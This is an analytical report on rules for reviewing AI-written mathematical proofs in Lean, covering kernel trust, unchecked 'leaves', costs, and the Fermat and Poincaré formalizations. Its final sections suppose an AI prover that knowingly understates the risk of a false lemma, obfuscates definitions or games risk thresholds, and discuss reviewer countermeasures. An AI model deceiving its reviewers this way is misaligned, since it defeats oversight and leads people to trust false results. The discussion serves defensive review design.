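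Lawrence Paulson, who is sceptical of the approach, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error the main kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialized in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, so they don't contradict Paulson's point about real proofs, but they show that the kernel and nanoda often fail in different places, which the defence relies on.

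Lean has since added stronger checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so con-leche isn't wholly independent of that kernel. A bug in Lean's compiler could also make con-leche go wrong, so there is a second version, con-ron, written in Rust. A single command now runs a project through all of these kernels. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, people used con-leche to check it.

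The largest Lean project that de Moura lists has over 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. The current method of rechecking proofs with outside kernels doesn't scale to that size, so Lean's developers are working on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

Lean's logic is a smaller worry. Lean uses type theory, while most mathematicians think of their work in terms of set theory. Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate between the two if one adds some very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, to set theory. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) make the connection more exact by proving that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals.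 For such a statement, trusting Lean's logic means trusting a theory that set theorists have studied for decades.

A small audit suggests that the statements deserve more attention than the kernels. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website's owners applied Buzzard's tests to 26 Lean files behind their pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The owners found these only by comparing the prose with the code. The site is small and its owners were checking their own work, so the rate may not apply elsewhere. They also found that two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean and eight theorems had different axiom reports, although nobody had edited the files.

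## Full formalization or accepted citations: the rules compared

Somebody has to read the final statement and its definitions, however much the kernel has checked. Beyond that, a journal or an AI company that reviews AI-written mathematics can choose how much an author may leave unchecked. It could adopt one of these rules:

- Complete proofs only: the kernel has accepted every step, and the theorem has no hypotheses except its own conditions.
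- Published citations only: the author may assume results from the literature but has to formalize everything new.
- Listed leaves: the author may leave any node informal, even a new lemma, if the proof comes with a full list of these nodes and somebody else audits them.

| Rule | Errors it catches | Main cost | True results it turns away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proofs only | Any false step | Formalizing old theory | Those that need theory nobody has formalized |
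| Published citations only | False steps in the new argument | Formalizing the new argument | Those that need unpublished results, or new lemmas that are hard to formalize |
| Listed leaves | False steps outside the leaves, and whatever the auditors find | Expert time | Few |

A rule that accepts only complete proofs would currently reject many correct results. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) used Theo, a system of AI agents, to formalize the main theorems of seven research papers. Two of the formalizations use only Lean's own axioms, but the other five assume well-known theorems from outside the paper, so the rule would reject them. *EconCSLib* includes four papers that are only partly formalized because no library has the theory they need. For example, one needs Poisson processes and stopping times, and two need results from computational complexity.

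Soltani Moakhar and colleagues favour assuming only published results. They think a formalization should prove what the paper proves and assume what it cites, because referees also read the proofs in a paper but don't usually recheck the proofs of results it cites. The rule still catches errors in the new argument. Theo found a gap in the published proof of one of the papers, from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

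New lemmas have no track record, which is a good reason to be stricter with them than with old theorems. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system that formalized two AI-assisted papers about Erdős problems, argues that machine-checked formalization, rather than prose, should guarantee the correctness of proofs that AI systems discover.

A rule that allows citations only to published results would still reject some correct proofs. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Kevin Buzzard mentions papers that assume results "known to the experts", and an author can't cite a proof that nobody has written down. The rule also needs a careful definition of "published". Otherwise an AI system could post a doubtful lemma as a preprint and cite it the next day.

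Listed leaves would accept both the folklore result and the doubtful lemma, so everything depends on the audit.

### Two formalizations of Fermat's Last Theorem

Until recently, nobody could have insisted on a complete formal proof of a theorem this deep. Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem has about £1 million in funding over five years, and he promised the funder only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. That would have been a conditional formalization, with those results cited from the literature.

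In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude formalized the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of Mathlib, and proved the 29,500 theorems that the final proof uses. People occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing one of Barry Mazur's theorems soon. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the comparator tool confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib.

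The agents saved work by proving the deep theorems only in the special cases they needed. The main argument covers prime exponents from 17 up, and an earlier formalization by other people covers the smaller ones. Removing a literature input therefore doesn't always require formalizing the whole cited theorem, but another project may need a different special case.

Buzzard compiled the code on a 96-core machine, and it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, reports that the build took about five and a half hours and used over 150 GB of memory. The comparator check took another 15 hours and up to 300 GB. A reviewer can rent such a machine, so these requirements are more inconvenient than prohibitive.

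The cost of writing the proof is harder to estimate. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million. The agents produced about six billion tokens of output, which would cost $150,000 at an illustrative price of $25 per million, and input tokens would add to that. The agents also had help from earlier human work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the opening reduction follows the blueprint of Buzzard's project, and the agents adapted 106 files from that project and the earlier formalization.

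Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the proof was correct, so he learned almost nothing new about the theorem from the formalization. The record of the run is more informative about unchecked leaves. Before agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. On the last morning, Claude reported that it had approved a false lemma. Another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that Claude had only argued about in its review. That evening, an agent objected to a different lemma that Claude had approved, and Claude found that part of it was false because it didn't require certain maps to respect the group structure.

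Under the listed-leaves rule, either lemma could have become an accepted leaf after a first audit that found no errors. When every leaf needs a formal proof, a false lemma that passes review mostly wastes the time of whoever tries to prove it.

### How quickly the libraries are growing

The rules can be compared directly on OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The new argument is short but depends on class field theory, a part of number theory that Mathlib didn't contain. Asher reports that a formalization that assumed two results from class field theory took about 33,000 lines, while one that assumed nothing took 1.2 million, about 36 times as many.

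*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much time and money full formalization takes. The conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003, says that a closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point is topologically a sphere. Three engineers and a group of mathematicians prepared from May to August, restarted in September, and finished the main phase in slightly more than two weeks. AI subscriptions and servers cost about $25,000, excluding salaries.

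The final proof has about 2.8 million lines, and an AI model classified 48% of the code as background theory. The book that the team followed cites one classical result, about smooth structures on three-dimensional spaces, in an opening footnote. Formalizing that result and its supporting theory took about 650,000 lines, or about $6,000 at the project's average cost per line.

Later projects can avoid repeating formalization work if the existing code is reusable. Zhang and colleagues note that the repository for Fermat's Last Theorem is labeled an unmaintained research artifact, and their own code needs a lot of reorganization before it can serve as a library. Axiom designed its formalization of the Stacks Project for reuse. It released the library on 4 November to fill a gap in algebraic geometry, where a new proof may need a long chain of background theorems before its main argument begins.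 An author can now import those theorems instead of assuming them.

Ordinary papers take much less work to formalize in fields where the background already exists. *Paper2Lean* (2026) covers 20 papers on mathematical optimization, whose formalizations total 110,910 lines after manual correction, or about 5,500 lines per paper. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports that more than a dozen mathematicians in his research community have verified their papers with AI since March. He says about ten hours of Lean classes were enough for him to check later that an AI system had formalized his papers correctly.

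Lean still covers some areas of mathematics better than others. A member of the company Math, Inc. told Scientific American that Lean lacked the building blocks for many areas. A rule requiring fully formalized proofs would therefore be a small burden in some fields and would block most new work in others, although the number of blocked fields is falling quickly.

### Should people formalize everything?

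Asher wants to remove the obstacle by formalizing all known mathematics, and supports Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a coordinated public project modelled on the Human Genome Project. Every new AI result requires formalizing the decades of work beneath it, and Asher argues that mathematicians should do this work once, for everyone. Lichtman estimates that the library would need about 10 billion lines. At the Poincaré project's rate, this would cost roughly $90 million in subscriptions and servers. The total cost would be higher, since people would also have to review the definitions.

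Avigad and colleagues support the goal but strongly oppose the hurry. They say a formal proof isn't worth much if nobody uses it, and that Anthropic's code for Fermat's Last Theorem probably has little ongoing value. After Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results on sphere packing, the original human team found it easier to start again, with AI help, than to clean up the code. "A lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all," they write. Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, calls their position a conditional yes.

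Avigad and colleagues' objection is weaker for a new proof that nobody understands. They accept that a formalization can be valuable for its correctness alone, citing OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The written proof is mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version leaves little doubt that the result is correct. A reviewer of such a proof needs to know whether it is right, and ugly code is enough for that. For the underlying theory, which many later proofs will share, they are probably right that quality matters more than speed.

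In *Asking the Right Question*, Brando Miranda argues that informal expert review will not scale by itself as AI-written arguments go further beyond what people can follow. This is a serious problem for the listed-leaves rule, which depends on experts having time to audit.

A formula in the paper by Nie and colleagues shows how much time experts would need. Suppose a share p of the submitted proofs is sound, and an AI filter rejects a share R of the flawed proofs and a share F of the sound ones. For each sound proof that gets through, an expert has to read on average

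1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F))

proofs. If 10% of submissions are sound, an expert without a filter reads ten proofs for each sound one. With the rates that OSVerify achieved on research problems using a fairly weak model, R = 58% and F = 5%, the expert still reads about five. If the rule demands complete proofs, R is 1 and the expert reads only one submission, and only its statement and definitions. Some sound results never reach the expert because their authors couldn't formalize them.

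### A budget for three leaves

A reviewer doesn't have to treat all leaves alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI-written proof has three leaves:

| Leaf | Chance it is false | Hours to formalize | Risk removed per hour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI-written lemma | 5% | 20 | 0.25 |
| Result from a preprint | 3% | 60 | 0.05 |
| Old textbook theorem | 0.1% | 300 | 0.0003 |

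By the union bound, the chance that at least one leaf is false is at most 8.1%. Formalizing the lemma and the preprint result takes 80 of the 380 hours and reduces this bound to 0.1%. The other 300 hours would remove only the remaining 0.1%.

The rules give different results here:

| Rule | Hours of formalization | Bound on the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Complete proofs only | 380 | 0% |
| Published citations only, without preprints | 80 | 0.1% |
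| Published citations only, with preprints | 20 | 3.1% |
| Listed leaves, after a clean audit | 0 | about 3.3% |

*The last row assumes that auditors recognize 60% of false leaves. Their time is extra.*

Whether a leaf is worth formalizing also depends on how much harm a false theorem would do. If other people would waste W hours relying on the false theorem, formalizing a leaf is worthwhile when the leaf's chance of being false times W exceeds the hours needed to formalize it. W must be more than 400 hours for the lemma, 2,000 hours for the preprint result, and 300,000 hours (about 150 working years) for the textbook theorem.

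Hardly any single paper puts 300,000 hours at risk, but if 1,000 papers rely on the textbook theorem, each has to put only 300 hours at risk to reach that total. This supports Asher's view that a shared library should cover standard theorems, even though the author of one paper would waste time by formalizing them alone. Once the library contains the theorem, the 300 hours fall to almost nothing for everyone else.

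The estimates should also change as the work proceeds. If a strong prover spends the 20 hours on the new lemma and fails to prove it, the chance that the lemma is false rises above 5%, because of the selection effect on open lemmas.

### What makes a leaf acceptable

If a reviewer does accept some leaves, the failures described so far suggest four conditions for each of them.

The author should state the leaf exactly, in Lean, and the prover should not be able to change the wording. Statements that existed before the proof are best, like the 50 in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, because nobody wrote them to help a particular argument succeed. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' Poincaré project, agents could report problems with the agreed statements of the 90 intermediate results, but only people could change them. Reviewers compared each statement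 with its source, then inspected how Lean had interpreted it, to find hidden assumptions. The review found a missing assumption in a result about deforming families of curves.

The leaf should be a hypothesis of the final theorem or, in a large collection like Google DeepMind's, a named axiom that readers always see listed with the theorem.

The source should be independent of the prover. Someone else should have published a proof before the prover needed the result, and a specialist should be able to read that proof. This condition provides most of the protection against obfuscated arguments. The two leaves about the prime factors of RSA-2048 can meet all the other conditions, since an author can state them exactly and list them, and nobody can refute the false one, but they fail this condition because neither has a published proof.

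Finally, someone other than the prover should try hard to refute the leaf, and to derive a contradiction from all the leaves together. In the LeBrun–Salamon audit, the search for counterexamples exposed both errors. Definitions should be tested too. Before using a new definition, Theo writes down several well-known properties the defined object should have and tries to prove them. A failure suggests that the definition is wrong or awkward to work with.

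A leaf that meets these conditions can still be temporary. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues propose "paper chaining", in which a theorem proved in one formalization replaces an axiom assumed in another, once people have confirmed that the two statements match. Someone would also have to check for circular dependencies, because two papers that each assume the other's theorem could both look complete. The agents on the Fermat project faced the same problem. Their platform checked each theorem separately and assumed the theorems it relied on, so their final recheck had to confirm that the proof graph contained no cycles.

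### When the prover supplies the numbers

The budget works only if the prover reports its estimates honestly. Suppose it knows that its new lemma is false, and reports a 0.1% risk and 400 hours of work instead of 5% and 20 hours. The lemma then drops to the bottom of the ranking, just below the textbook theorem. The reviewer formalizes the preprint result, sees a remaining risk of 0.2%, and may decide to stop. The original estimate for the lemma would have put the remaining risk at 5.1%, and the proof is certain to fail because the lemma is false.

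False estimates would be hard to spot because honest ones are often far off. During the Fermat project, Claude took two hours and sixteen minutes to finish a step that another agent had estimated would take weeks. An agent estimated that another lemma would take a few days, but it turned out to need a theorem that the project had estimated would take months. A prover could also make a false lemma slow to check by stating it with unfamiliar definitions, and its estimate of the work required would then be accurate.

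The prover's choice of leaves can also defeat a limit on risk. Suppose the reviewer accepts any leaf with less than a 0.1% chance of being false. Each leaf in Barnes and Christiano's tree of 1,024 claims is just under 0.1% likely to be false, so every leaf passes, although the argument is certain to fail. The limit therefore has to apply to the sum of the risks, which is 100% here. Even then, a prover that supplies the estimates can understate each leaf's risk.

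Reviewers can reduce this control. They can assign the same risk to every new lemma, whatever the prover reports, and have a different AI system estimate the hours by attempting the proof. They can also formalize some randomly chosen leaves, regardless of the ranking, and treat any failure as suspicious, even if the prover has a plausible explanation.

A reviewer who accepts only complete proofs doesn't need any of these estimates, so the prover gains nothing by misreporting them, though it can still choose the definitions.
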